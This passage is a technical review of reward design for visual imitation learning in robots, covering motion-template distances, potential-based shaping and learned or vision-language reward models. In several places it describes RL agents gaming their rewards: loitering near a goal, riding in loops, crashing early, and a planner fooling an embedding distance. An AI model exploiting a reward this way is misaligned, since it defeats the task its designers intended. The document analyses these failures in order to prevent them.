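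$$D=\sqrt{0.25+0.09+0.49+0.01}=\sqrt{0.84}\approx 0.92, \qquad F=e^{-0.92}\approx 0.40$$

The gripper makes the same movement as before but gets about half the reward. It can get back to 0.75 by sweeping at right angles to the demonstrated direction, and training will teach it to do that. In this case the designer can fix the problem by rotating the picture. Rotation won't work if the camera moves from above the table to beside it, because the camera then records different surfaces and some movements run towards the lens.

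The aerobics experiment of Bobick and Davis suggests how much camera direction matters. Motion templates change slowly as the camera moves around a person, so Bobick and Davis stored examples of the 18 exercises from seven directions, 30 degrees apart. A new subject then performed the exercises in front of a camera 30 degrees to one side. The program identified 12 of the 18, even though the stored examples included that angle. Some exercises look alike from certain directions, just as sitting down and crouching look almost identical from the front. Adding a second camera at right angles to the first reduced the errors to three. The experiment compared overall shape statistics rather than HOG lists, so the numbers don't apply directly here. Rewarding a learner is also harder than recognising an exercise, because recognition only requires the correct exercise to be the nearest match, whereas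 a learner needs a distance that shrinks as its attempts improve.

Movement in the background can also lower the reward, regardless of what the gripper does. If a curtain stirs at the edge of the gripper's picture, it enlarges the cropping rectangle, just as a speck of camera noise does, and rescaling then distorts the angles of the sweep. Bobick and Davis report that their method would also fail with two people in view, and that body parts the action doesn't constrain cause trouble. For example, someone throwing a ball may or may not move their legs, and the template looks quite different in the two cases.

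The measure also assumes that the two bodies have corresponding parts in the same layout. If the person reaches in from the far side of the table and the gripper from the near side, the forearm and the robot arm leave their traces in opposite cells, even when the two sweeps agree closely.

A body part that the learner lacks has a less obvious effect. The happy face that Lucey and colleagues give as an example combines raised cheeks with pulled lip corners and parted lips, and the simulated Kobian has no movable cheeks. Suppose the goal template has 100 cells, and 20 of them lie over moving cheeks, each with the toy histogram (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). In the learner's template these cells stay empty. Even if everything else matches perfectly, the distance, divided by the square root of the number of cells, is

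$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2)}{100}}\approx 0.30$$

and the reward can't exceed 0.74. That ceiling would be harmless on its own, since the best available face would still earn the most. But if the eyebrows and mouth are also off by 0.1, the total distance rises only to 0.32 and the reward falls only to 0.73. On a face with cheeks that matched, the same error would have lowered the reward from 1 to 0.90. The learner has about an eighth of the usual incentive to correct the parts that it does have. Surprise depends mostly on the eyebrows and mouth, which Kobian can move. This may be part of the reason why surprise converged and happiness did not, though Edwards and colleagues offer no explanation.

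Finally, the two movements need to run in a similar direction and order, but a gripper that fetches the blocks one at a time also moves back between trips. On the five-pixel strip, a fingertip that moves right in three steps and then returns leaves 6 6 5 4 0, because the return overwrites the push. With bins that cover the full 360 degrees, this template shows a movement in the wrong direction, and the gripper earns more if it stops after the first block. Bins that cover only 180 degrees avoid the penalty but ignore the direction of the first sweep. Neither choice rewards the gripper for fetching the remaining blocks.

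### Motion templates as short sub-goals

Edwards and Isbell obtained the goal in a different way with the Motion GAN, a model that draws a likely motion template from a still image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. Here, the generator draws templates, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A program makes the training examples by cutting ordinary videos into short pieces and pairing the first frame of each piece with the motion template of the whole piece, so nobody has to label anything.

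One model learned from 1,200 pairs from videos of a robot arm pushing objects around a bin, with five frames per piece. For new pictures of the bin, it predicted that the arm and objects close to the gripper would move and that the other objects would stay still. Another model learned from 101,227 pairs from recordings of people playing video games, with ten frames per piece. In platform games it had not seen, it predicted that the background would stay still and that the player would move from left to right. It even picked out the animals and people in photographs from wildlife documentaries.

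A still picture usually allows more than one continuation, so another version had several outputs. Training penalised only the output closest to the real template for its error, which let the others specialise. In the games, one output came to predict a move to the left, another a move to the right and a third a jump.

If such a model worked reliably, it would remove several of the assumptions above. The goal would show the learner's own scene from its own camera and cover only a few frames. Later movement would then have less time to overwrite earlier movement, and a gripper could receive a new sub-goal for each trip. Edwards and Isbell planned to generate a new goal every few steps and compare it with a template of the learner's latest frames, using the discriminator's internal features instead of HOG. A second part of the reward would depend on whether the discriminator classified the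 learner's motion as natural.

They tested only the drawing of the templates, by looking at examples, and report that some predictions were meaningless. The larger gap is that a likely movement may not be the desired one. A gripper next to a block will probably push it, but the picture doesn't show that the block belongs in the pink zone. The players in the training videos nearly always headed right, so the model had learned a convention of platform games. Someone still has to define the task by choosing among the possible movements.

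### Tasks that still suit a hand-written measure

In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) set out to learn from data the kind of match that the 2016 work had specified by hand. A fixed formula is still a sensible choice when no match across bodies or cameras is needed, because it requires no training data and a designer can check every step.

In *RefineSVG* (2026), for example, Liu, Mao and colleagues trained a model to reproduce a picture as SVG code, which stores images as drawing commands. A program renders the code and compares the result with the target on the same canvas, so each pixel has an exact counterpart. One part of the reward is e raised to −3 times the mean squared pixel error, which is nearly the 2016 formula. An error of 0.41 earns 0.29 and an error of 0.06 earns 0.83. Even with this exact alignment, the pixel comparison has a weight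 of only 0.3, against 0.5 for features from a trained network, because pixel error reacts too strongly to small, barely visible shifts. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) also uses a pixel distance, but first gives both images the same mean brightness and contrast, so a drawing that is slightly too dark all over is not penalized.

The sweeping task can nearly meet these conditions if the designer gives up the human video. The simulator can render the finished scene from the learner's overhead camera and leave the gripper out of both this goal image and the learner's current image. The two images then differ only in the blocks, and how the blocks reached the zone does not affect the reward. On a real table, the designer could photograph the finished arrangement and move the arm out of view before each comparison, but having to move the arm limits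 the reward to the end of the episode.

Hand-written distances also remain common for humanoid robots that copy whole-body movements, but these distances compare poses instead of pictures. *MimicX* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses software to recover a person's three-dimensional movement from a video and transfer it to the joints of a Unitree G1 robot. The reward falls exponentially with the squared error between the robot's position and the transferred one. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) does much the same with errors in joint angles, joint speeds, the overall position of the body and the positions of its end effectors, even when the person in the video fails at the task. In both cases the formula can be simple because other software has already accounted for the camera and the change of body.

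A policy can match the demonstration better and still perform worse. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy further on a kung fu routine, one new version raised the reward from 0.571 to 0.628. In repeated tests, its worst run failed after 677 steps, whereas the old policy had lasted at least 879, so they kept the old policy.

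## Turning a distance into a reward

A similarity measure gives a distance D between the learner's images and the goal, but reinforcement learning needs a reward. Different formulas for converting the same D into a reward can train the learner to finish the task, wait next to the goal or crash on purpose.

### Three agents, one distance

Suppose three agents start at distance D = 2, in episodes of at most 100 steps. Agent A completes the task. Its distance averages 1.2 over the first 19 steps and reaches 0 at step 20, which ends its episode. Agent B moves immediately to D = 0.5 and stays there for 100 steps without finishing the task. Agent C crashes at step 1 with D still at 2, which also ends its episode. The table shows each agent's total undiscounted reward, treating A's distance as a constant 1.2 until it finishes.

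| Reward at each step | A finishes | B loiters | C crashes | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−D) | 6.7 | 61 | 0.14 | B |
| −D | −23 | −50 | −2 | C |
| Decrease in D | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | A |

With e^(−D), the formula of Edwards and colleagues, A earns 0.30 on each of 19 steps and then 1 for the perfect match, while B earns 0.61 on each of 100 steps. B still earns more with discounting at γ = 0.99, where the totals are 38 for B and 6 for A. With −D, which Zakka and colleagues use with a learned distance, every step spent short of the goal earns a negative reward, so the shortest episode has the highest total.

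Subtracting a constant from the reward can change which behavior earns the highest total, even though it doesn't change how the images rank. If the designer subtracts 1 from every e^(−D) reward, the totals become −13, −39 and −0.9, and crashing has the highest total.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the pull towards long episodes survival bias and the pull towards short ones termination bias. It attributes both to the program implicitly giving the state after the end of an episode a reward of 0, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a small test for the problem. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A learning method with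 a built-in bias does well on one version and badly on the other, so a good score on a single task, such as Flappy Bird, can just mean that the bias suits that task.

Loitering also turns up in much newer systems. *Dejavu* (2025), which rewards a robot for resembling frames retrieved from past experience, describes how an agent can find a similar-looking pose and then keep "vibrating in place". In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot rewarded for facing its target collected the reward by standing still. The remedy was a small penalty per step. *Reward-Zero* (2026) still gives a bonus at every step based on the estimated level of completion, so an agent that stops at a high level keeps earning it.

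### Paying for the change

When the reward is the decrease in D, all the distances in between cancel:

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{N-1}-D_N)=D_0-D_N$$

B therefore earns its 1.5 once, for the first move, and nothing for staying. Moving away and coming back also earns nothing, because the agent loses as much reward on the retreat as it gains on the return. If the two didn't cancel, an agent could collect reward by going in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when an agent they rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop.

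A designer can bring the loop back by accident. If the reward counts decreases in D but ignores increases, an agent that alternates between D = 0.5 and D = 0.6 gets 0.1 every second step, or 5 over 100 steps, which is more than A gets for doing the task. The progress term in *Dejavu* counts only positive progress, but the reward also includes separate terms for motion, idling and time.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward in models trained to inspect images with tools, tracking which sub-goals each model had completed. Rewarding changes in the number of completed sub-goals led to a task completion rate 3.2 percentage points higher than rewarding the number itself at every step. The gap may be modest partly because the action budget was fixed, which limits how much an agent can gain by prolonging an episode.

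The decrease in D has its own weakness once the learner discounts later rewards. In the example, A gains 0.8 at the start and 1.2 at step 20. With γ = 0.99 its total is 1.79, still ahead of B's 1.5. With γ = 0.95 it drops to 1.25, and B wins. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, explain why. If Φ is the estimated progress and the episode never ends, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t)=-\Phi_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t$$

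The right-hand side is a constant plus a reward for the level of progress at each step, so reaching a mediocre level quickly can still beat completing the task slowly. Unlike with e^(−D), an episode that stops is scored as if its last level continued forever, so finishing early no longer cuts off the reward.

### Potential-based shaping

The standard correction comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer starts with a reward R that defines the task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and adds a shaping term:

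$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and Φ, the potential, is any function that scores states, such as −D, e^(−D) or an estimate of progress. The added term leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

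Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when episodes end. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so over an episode of N steps only the two ends remain:

$$U_\Phi = U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

U is the discounted total of the original reward, and U_Φ is the total with shaping. The learner can't change the starting potential Φ(s₀), but its actions affect which state the episode ends in. In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the state with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time.

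This protects the original task, but it also means the distance can't define a task by itself. With Φ = −D, no discounting and a final potential of zero, the shaping term gives A, B and C exactly 2 each. If success adds 1, the totals are 3, 2 and 2. A wins because of the success signal, and loitering ties with crashing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the general point that if only reaching the goal is rewarded, all episodes that miss it have equal totals.

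The plain decrease in D is this shaping term with the final potential left in, so its ranking of 2, 1.5 and 0 comes entirely from the part that Grześ removes. If the final potential stays in, similarity to the picture defines the task, and any mistakes in the similarity measure become part of it. Setting the final potential to zero means that the picture affects only the speed of learning, and success has to be detected some other way. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* leaves the final potential in, accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

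Shaping helps even if all episodes that miss the goal have equal totals, because the learner updates its estimates after single steps, long before the totals balance. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from value estimates based on the potential, so shaping gives the learner a head start. In simulation, Tan and colleagues reached 81.0% success with shaping and 79.9% with a success signal alone, but shaping reduced the attempts needed to get most of the way there from 560 to 395. On three real-robot tasks, removing the potential-based form cut success from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robot settled for states that were nearly good enough.

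A wrong potential mainly slows learning. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained a potential on a model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. When they replaced the model with a simulated judge that was always wrong, the learner still ended up optimising the true success reward. On three of their other tasks, using the same kind of learned score directly as a reward interfered with learning a good policy.

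### Episode length, scale and success

The simplest fix for e^(−D) and −D is to give every episode the same length. If A holds the finished state until step 100 and C stays at D = 2 after its crash, the totals for A, B and C become 87, 61 and 14 under e^(−D), and −23, −50 and −200 under −D. Both formulas now rank the agents correctly, and adding a constant to the reward no longer changes the ranking. Müller and Kudenko ran every episode for 500 steps in one simulator and 280 in the other, to encourage policies that reach the goal and stay there. Fixed lengths still favour speed. If A needed 58 steps to finish, with the same average distance on the way, it would again lose to B under e^(−D).

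Some episodes have to end early, for example when a robot falls over. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) therefore learns a reward r_a for an artificial state that follows the end and continues forever. This adds γr_a/(1−γ) to the last reward, which is 99 when γ = 0.99 and r_a = 1. In practice, adding this sum directly was much less stable than letting the learner estimate the value of the artificial state step by step.

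**Rewarding only at the end.** If the program gives a single reward of e^(−D), for the last image, the agents receive 1, 0.61 and 0.14, which ranks them correctly. The learner then has to work out which of its steps helped. This is harder if the final reward is just success or failure. *Tev* (2026), which concerns software agents on long tasks, reports a batch of 192 attempts that all scored 0. The training algorithm compares attempts within a group, so it had no differences to learn from. *Tev* adds a progress reward with a weight λ and calculates how far this can mislead. With λ = 0.25, the total reward can favour the less successful of two policies only if their success rates differ by less than 0.2. A middle course is to give a reward at the end of each sub-goal, as *Agentic-VLA* (2026) does by comparing the frames at the sub-goal's start and end.

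**Adding a success bonus.** A bonus added to e^(−D) has to exceed all the reward the learner could collect by waiting. In the example, that means more than 54, so a bonus of 1 changes nothing. With potential-based shaping, a bonus of 1 is enough. *Think before Go* (2026) describes a reward with several of these parts, for robots that navigate to the place shown in a photograph. It rewards the robot for reducing its walking distance to the goal and, within 1 metre of the goal, for turning towards the correct view. It subtracts a small penalty at each step, and adds 5 for reaching the area and another 5 for facing within 25 degrees of the photographed view. Agents can still waste time going back and forth in ambiguous corridors.

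**Stopping at success.** A program can end the episode when D falls below a threshold. If the reward at each step is e^(−D), the agent can earn more by staying just above the threshold than by crossing it. With a threshold of 0.05, an agent that stays at D = 0.06 for 100 steps earns about 94, while one that crosses the threshold gives up the reward from the remaining steps. A success bonus and the decision to stop also depend on a detector that makes errors. Tan and colleagues count the task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so a single overestimate can both guide the robot to a wrong state and reward it for arriving there. Their derivation assumes an endless episode, so a builder who stops at success should also set the final potential to zero.

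**Choosing the scale.** Multiplying D by 10 inside the exponential puts A ahead of B, 1.00 to 0.67. But it also shrinks the reward at the starting distance to about two billionths, so the learner can hardly tell whether its first moves help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards only marginally sped up learning on a humanoid robot, but were much less sensitive to the scale of the reward terms.

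The potential's scale still affects the last step, where the agent receives the success reward minus the previous potential. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below 0.9 for a success reward of 1, so that finishing always gives a positive reward. With a potential of 5, the reward for that step would be −4. The potential's sign also matters while the learner's estimates are still rough. With γ = 0.99, standing still at D = 0.5 gives a shaping reward of −0.006 per step if Φ = e^(−D), but +0.005 if Φ = −D.

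**Adding an exploration bonus.** Where the distance barely changes between states, a designer can reward the learner for visiting unfamiliar ones. But this bonus can also distract the learner from the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based form and sets the potential to zero at the last step, so that they encourage exploration without changing the best policy.

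### How recent systems pay for progress

As of 2026, many robot systems estimate progress, usually from 0 to 1, instead of computing a raw distance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey models that estimate progress in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and distinguish those that output a score, a change between two observations, a ranking or a reward program. They consider changes a natural fit for reinforcement learning, although small errors accumulate when the changes are summed.

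*Event2Reward* (2026) uses a score p as a potential and adds β(γp′ − p) to the environment's reward, where β is the weight. This works as intended only if p falls when the robot undoes its work. If a block rolls back out of the zone and p keeps rising, the robot earns a reward for losing the block.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimates of backward progress. It compares the robot's last few frames with every part of one successful demonstration and uses the position of the best match to measure progress. The reward is 1 when a sufficiently confident match lies beyond the furthest point so far and 0 otherwise, so waiting and repeating add nothing. Using the similarity itself as the reward did worse across nine simulated tasks. On a real robot that folded clothes, 90 training episodes raised success from 2 to 25 out of 30, compared with 7 out of 30 with only a success signal.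 Oddly, the reward ignores the size of an advance, so passing ten points one by one gives a total of 10, while jumping straight to the tenth gives 1. It also doesn't penalize undoing progress.

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into steps and uses a different reward for each. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, checks whether the current step is complete. If so, the program gives a one-time bonus and switches to the next reward. Across 75 simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 49.0% of the time. Policies trained with rewards from five models that scored overall progress succeeded between 4.4% and 11.8% of the time, and four of the five did worse than the 8.8% achieved by rewarding final success alone. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the rewards within each step use exact positions from the simulator.

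Learned scores often change during training, so the many algorithms that store and reuse past steps can mix old rewards with new ones. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards after every update of the potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) also examines the further conditions the guarantee depends on when experience is stored or rewards are rescaled.

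### Rewards that depend on the past

Like motion templates, a best-so-far progress mark and a step counter depend on what happened earlier. If the same camera image gets a reward of 0.87 after one approach and 0.36 after another, a learner that sees only the image will learn a single estimate, about 0.6 if the two are equally common. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the potential depends on all the states visited so far. But the learner still needs that history, or a summary of it, to predict its rewards.

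The usual remedy is to stack the last few frames. This preserves detail, but each added frame takes more memory, and anything older than the stack is lost. The moving average that Edwards and colleagues used for the games avoids that growth, but older frames fade from it quickly. With λ = 0.7, a frame from 20 steps ago contributes about 0.02% of the picture, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image and too little to show which block the gripper moved first.

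For the robot face, the learner's input is a motion template, which contains everything the current reward depends on. The template doesn't fully determine the next reward, because the program also needs the last camera image to find what moves next. A builder can give the learner both the template and that image.

A progress reward may need only one extra number. In *RARM* that would be the furthest point so far, and in *RoboStep* it is the index of the current step. Zhang, Yi and colleagues trained policies with and without this index on a subset of their tasks, and average success was 67.8% with it and 46.9% without. The index helped on two collections of tasks with mostly rigid objects but made almost no difference on cloth and fluids.

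## Learning the similarity measure from data

All of these formulas take the distance D as given, so any errors in D carry over to the reward. The hand-written D is unreliable when the camera turns or when the demonstrator has parts that the learner lacks, and no choice of cell size or duration fixes that. The alternative is to train a neural network to measure the match. Training requires examples of images that belong together, or of attempts that are better than others, and the methods differ mainly in where those examples come from.

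### Matched pairs

Edwards and colleagues trained their Cross-Domain Perceptual Rewards (CDPR) of 2017 on matched pairs. Each pair consists of an image G from the learner's world and an image Ĝ that stands for the same goal in some other world. Two networks of the same design but with separate weights serve as encoders: each turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. With f for the learner's encoder and h for the goal's, the reward is the dot product of the two lists:

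$$R(G_i,\hat G_j)=f(G_i)\cdot h(\hat G_j)$$

The goal can be something other than a picture of the task. In one test, the learner moved through a maze with up to three coloured rooms. The goal was either a photograph of a hand making the sign-language letter for the target room's colour or a spectrogram (an image of a sound's frequencies over time) of a voice saying which room to go to. In the other test, the learner played notes on a synthesized piano, and the goal was a guitar recording of the song or its sheet music. An encoder can learn from examples how a hand sign relates to a map of a maze, whereas a histogram of edges is useless for comparing them.

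Training repeatedly picks two pairs, i and j, and reduces the loss

$$\mathcal L=\max\big(0,\,R(G_j,\hat G_i)-R(G_i,\hat G_i)+1\big)+\max\big(0,\,R(G_i,\hat G_j)-R(G_i,\hat G_i)+1\big)$$

Suppose the blue room scores 3 with the sign for B and 1 with the sign for G, while the green room scores 2.5 with the sign for B. The first term is 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 0.5, because the green room's score with the sign for B is within 1 of the blue room's, and the second term is 0. Training changes the encoders until the matched pair scores at least 1 higher than both mismatched pairs.

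The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves it unchanged. But adding this constant can let an agent get more total reward by loitering than by finishing the task. The loss also constrains rewards only for images that appear in the training pairs.

To test the result, Edwards and colleagues introduced goal retrieval accuracy. The program takes an unseen image from the learner's world, computes its reward with each candidate goal, and counts a success if the correct goal gives the highest reward. On 5,000 unseen pairs, the accuracy was 0.98 for hand signs, 0.986 for speech, 0.904 for guitar and 0.888 for sheet music. Random guessing scores 0.342 in the maze and only 0.002 in the music task, so the lower figures for music are arguably more impressive.

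High retrieval accuracy did not guarantee learning. The learner did well in both test mazes with spoken goals, but in only one with hand signs. A map of the rewards showed that the hand-sign version also gave reward in the hallways, where the learner could collect it without entering the room. Retrieval accuracy doesn't detect this problem because it is measured by ranking goals for a fixed image from the learner, while a learner with a fixed goal needs a ranking of its own images, including hallways that appeared in no training pair. Edwards and colleagues suggest adding random states to the training data. In the music task they avoided the problem by giving the reward only at the end of the song.

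For the sweeping gripper, a designer would have to pair photographs of tables that a person has finished with and simulator images of the same arrangement. A trained CDPR works for new goals of the same kind without further training, but each new kind of goal requires a new CDPR. Edwards and colleagues generated their pairs automatically and did not examine how many the method needs. Pairs tend to be easiest to produce where the method is least necessary, because a designer who can generate them automatically often has a simulator that could compute an ordinary reward.

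### Features from an image classifier

A network trained for a different purpose can supply the embedding without any pairs. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) uses Inception, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. Its inner layers respond to edges, textures and object parts, and produce about 1.45 million numbers per image.

Comparing all those numbers with a single goal picture has a drawback that also applies to HOG: the picture doesn't show which features matter. A learner might try to reproduce the shadow on a door and leave the door shut. Several demonstrations help, because features that matter should take similar values in all of them. In the simplest version of the method, the program fits a mean μ and a standard deviation σ to each feature s over the frames of one step of the task. Apart from a constant, the reward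 for that step is

$$R(s)=-\sum_i\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

If a feature is 0.2 away from its mean, the penalty is 2 when its standard deviation in the demonstrations was 0.1, but 0.02 when it was 1. The formula falsely treats all features and all moments as independent. Sermanet and colleagues accepted this inaccuracy to learn from 11 to 19 short videos per task without overfitting.

The program also finds the steps by itself, by trying every way of cutting a video into a chosen number of segments and keeping the one with the lowest average standard deviation within segments. If a feature takes the values 1, 1, 2, 8, 9, 9 over six frames, cutting in the middle gives an average of 0.47, and cutting one frame earlier gives 1.46. A simple classifier then learns to recognise each step from the network's features. The total reward gives each step twice the weight of the step before,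 so each step is worth more than all the earlier ones together.

The detected steps only roughly matched those marked by people. Sermanet and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of frames in both the detected and marked steps by the number in either. With two steps, the overlap was 75.0% for opening a door and 69.2% for pouring a drink, compared with about a third for random guesses. With three steps, it fell to 53.6% and 49.6%. In one pouring video, the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the clear liquid looked too much like the glass.

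This was still enough for a real robot to learn to open a door. Training started from a hand-guided movement that succeeded about 10% of the time and ran for 11 rounds of ten attempts. Success reached 100% even when the reward came only from videos of people using their own hands, and it did so about as quickly as with a reward from a motion sensor in the door handle. The task was easier than learning from scratch because the reward only had to separate better attempts from worse ones in a set that was already close to succeeding. The viewpoint was also fixed.

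### A distance that counts the steps to the goal

Features that are good for recognizing objects don't necessarily give a distance that shrinks as a task advances. Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), introduced in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022), trains the embedding to give such a distance. It learns from the order of frames in Ego4D, a large collection of videos filmed with head-worn cameras, so it doesn't need labels or descriptions of what the people were doing.

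The method treats every clip as a successful attempt to reach its own last frame, with a reward of −1 for each frame before that. Learning a policy from such clips would require the people's actions. Ma and colleagues derived an equivalent problem that involves only value estimates, under the assumption that each action has a predictable result, so pairs of consecutive frames are enough. They use the distance d between two embeddings, with its sign reversed, as the value estimate. For a frame o, the next frame o′ and a goal frame g, the aim is

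$$d(o,g)=1+\gamma\,d(o',g),\qquad d(g,g)=0$$

A frame k steps before the goal should therefore have the distance

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, this is 1 for one step, 9.6 for ten steps and 63 for a hundred. The embedding distance thus represents the discounted number of steps a person would need to get from one image to the other. In practice, the distances only approximate this, but they tend to fall more smoothly over a video than distances from other networks.

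The reward is the decrease in d from one image to the next, so waiting earns nothing. The last step before the goal earns 1, and a step a hundred frames from the goal earns 0.37. In long tasks, the learner therefore gets a weaker signal at the beginning, when it needs guidance most.

Ma and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera positions. A planner tried sequences of actions in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward. It solved about 30% of the easier versions of the tasks, and up to 44% when it tried more sequences. They also tested rewards based on features from an ordinary image classifier and from R3M, a network trained on the same human videos partly by a time-contrastive method. With these features, trying more sequences often lowered the success rate. The planner had found images that were close to the goal image in the embedding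 even though the objects in the kitchen were not close to their goal state, which is a form of reward hacking.

On a real arm, Ma and colleagues used the reward to weight the steps of about 20 demonstrations, so that the policy focused on copying the steps that brought the goal closer. Compared with unweighted copying on the same features, this raised success in ten trials from 20% to 90% for folding a towel and from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer. When they trained VIP on only those demonstrations, the policies failed on every task, and a safety check nearly always stopped the arm.

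VIP learned from human videos, but its kitchen tests didn't use human demonstrators. The goal images came from the robot's own environment and the same camera as the learner's images. The results therefore don't show whether the distance VIP measures between an image of a robot's table and one of a person's table is meaningful.

### Grading attempts with a vision-language model

General reward models take a video of an attempt and a written instruction, rather than a goal picture, and output a score. Most are vision-language models trained further on robot videos. Those videos are mostly successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes can reach a low error by giving every attempt the maximum score. Developers therefore have to find or create videos of failed attempts.

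Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made lower-scoring examples from successful ones in two ways. The first keeps the video but changes the instruction, so a robot that puts a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for cleaning the pot. The second cuts the video short, before the task is finished. Another model checks the results and rejects doubtful ones. Grades run from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (a final state that meets every requirement). Together with real attempts that people had scored, this gave about 45,000 training examples.

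Both kinds of artificial failure made the reward model more accurate. The smaller RoboReward model, with 4 billion parameters, had a mean error of 0.845 grades on unseen tasks. Its error was 1.075 when it was trained without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without any artificial failures. The real failures in the training data couldn't make up for the missing artificial ones because they came from only one type of robot.

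Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose grades people had verified. Their 8-billion-parameter model came first with an error of 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Most of the other models dated from 2025. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, tested newer ones on the same benchmark in October 2026, along with their own reward model, Flora. Its makers report these mean errors, where lower is better:

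| Model | Mean error in grades |
|---|---|
| Flora | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 |

The RoboReward figure comes from Lee and colleagues, and the models received different numbers of frames, so small gaps mean little. Still, RoboReward no longer leads, though several large general models released after it remain behind it. Leng and colleagues attribute Flora's lead over GPT-6 Astra to tasks that were only partly completed.

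Average errors also hide large differences between robots and camera views. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one collection of videos and 1.366 on another. The larger RoboReward model, the best of the 22 overall, had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot. Further training doesn't reliably reduce these differences. In *Robo2Process* (2026), extra training on the stages of tasks lowered the overall error of both RoboReward models, but the larger one got slightly worse on RoboArena, the part of the benchmark with real policy failures. Anyone planning to use such a model should therefore test it on attempts by their own robot, filmed with their own camera.

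A lower error does seem to help learning. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. They then trained a real arm on two new tasks, with a single reward at the end of each attempt:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (error 0.906) | 10% | 45% |
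| RoboReward (error 0.665) | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each percentage is based on 20 trials. The person gave only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, so correct judgements mattered more here than fine gradations.

### Learning from comparisons

A single grade at the end gives little information about which movements helped. To get a score at every frame, developers often label frame t of a successful T-frame video with the progress t/T, so a frame halfway through is labeled 50%. Failed attempts have no obvious progress labels, because progress may rise, stop and fall.

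Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, avoid the need for such labels by adding comparisons. Their model learns progress from successful videos, and it also learns to pick the better of two videos for a given instruction. The pairs have three origins:

- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them
- a video that runs forward and one that partly runs backward, as if the robot had undone its work

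The program reduces all videos to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The training set contains over a million attempts by 21 types of robot and by people.

The benefit appears only in tests that include failures. A common measure correlates the predicted progress with elapsed time over successful videos. A better one for this purpose is Kendall's τ, which takes attempts of known quality and compares the order of their final scores with the true order:

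$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

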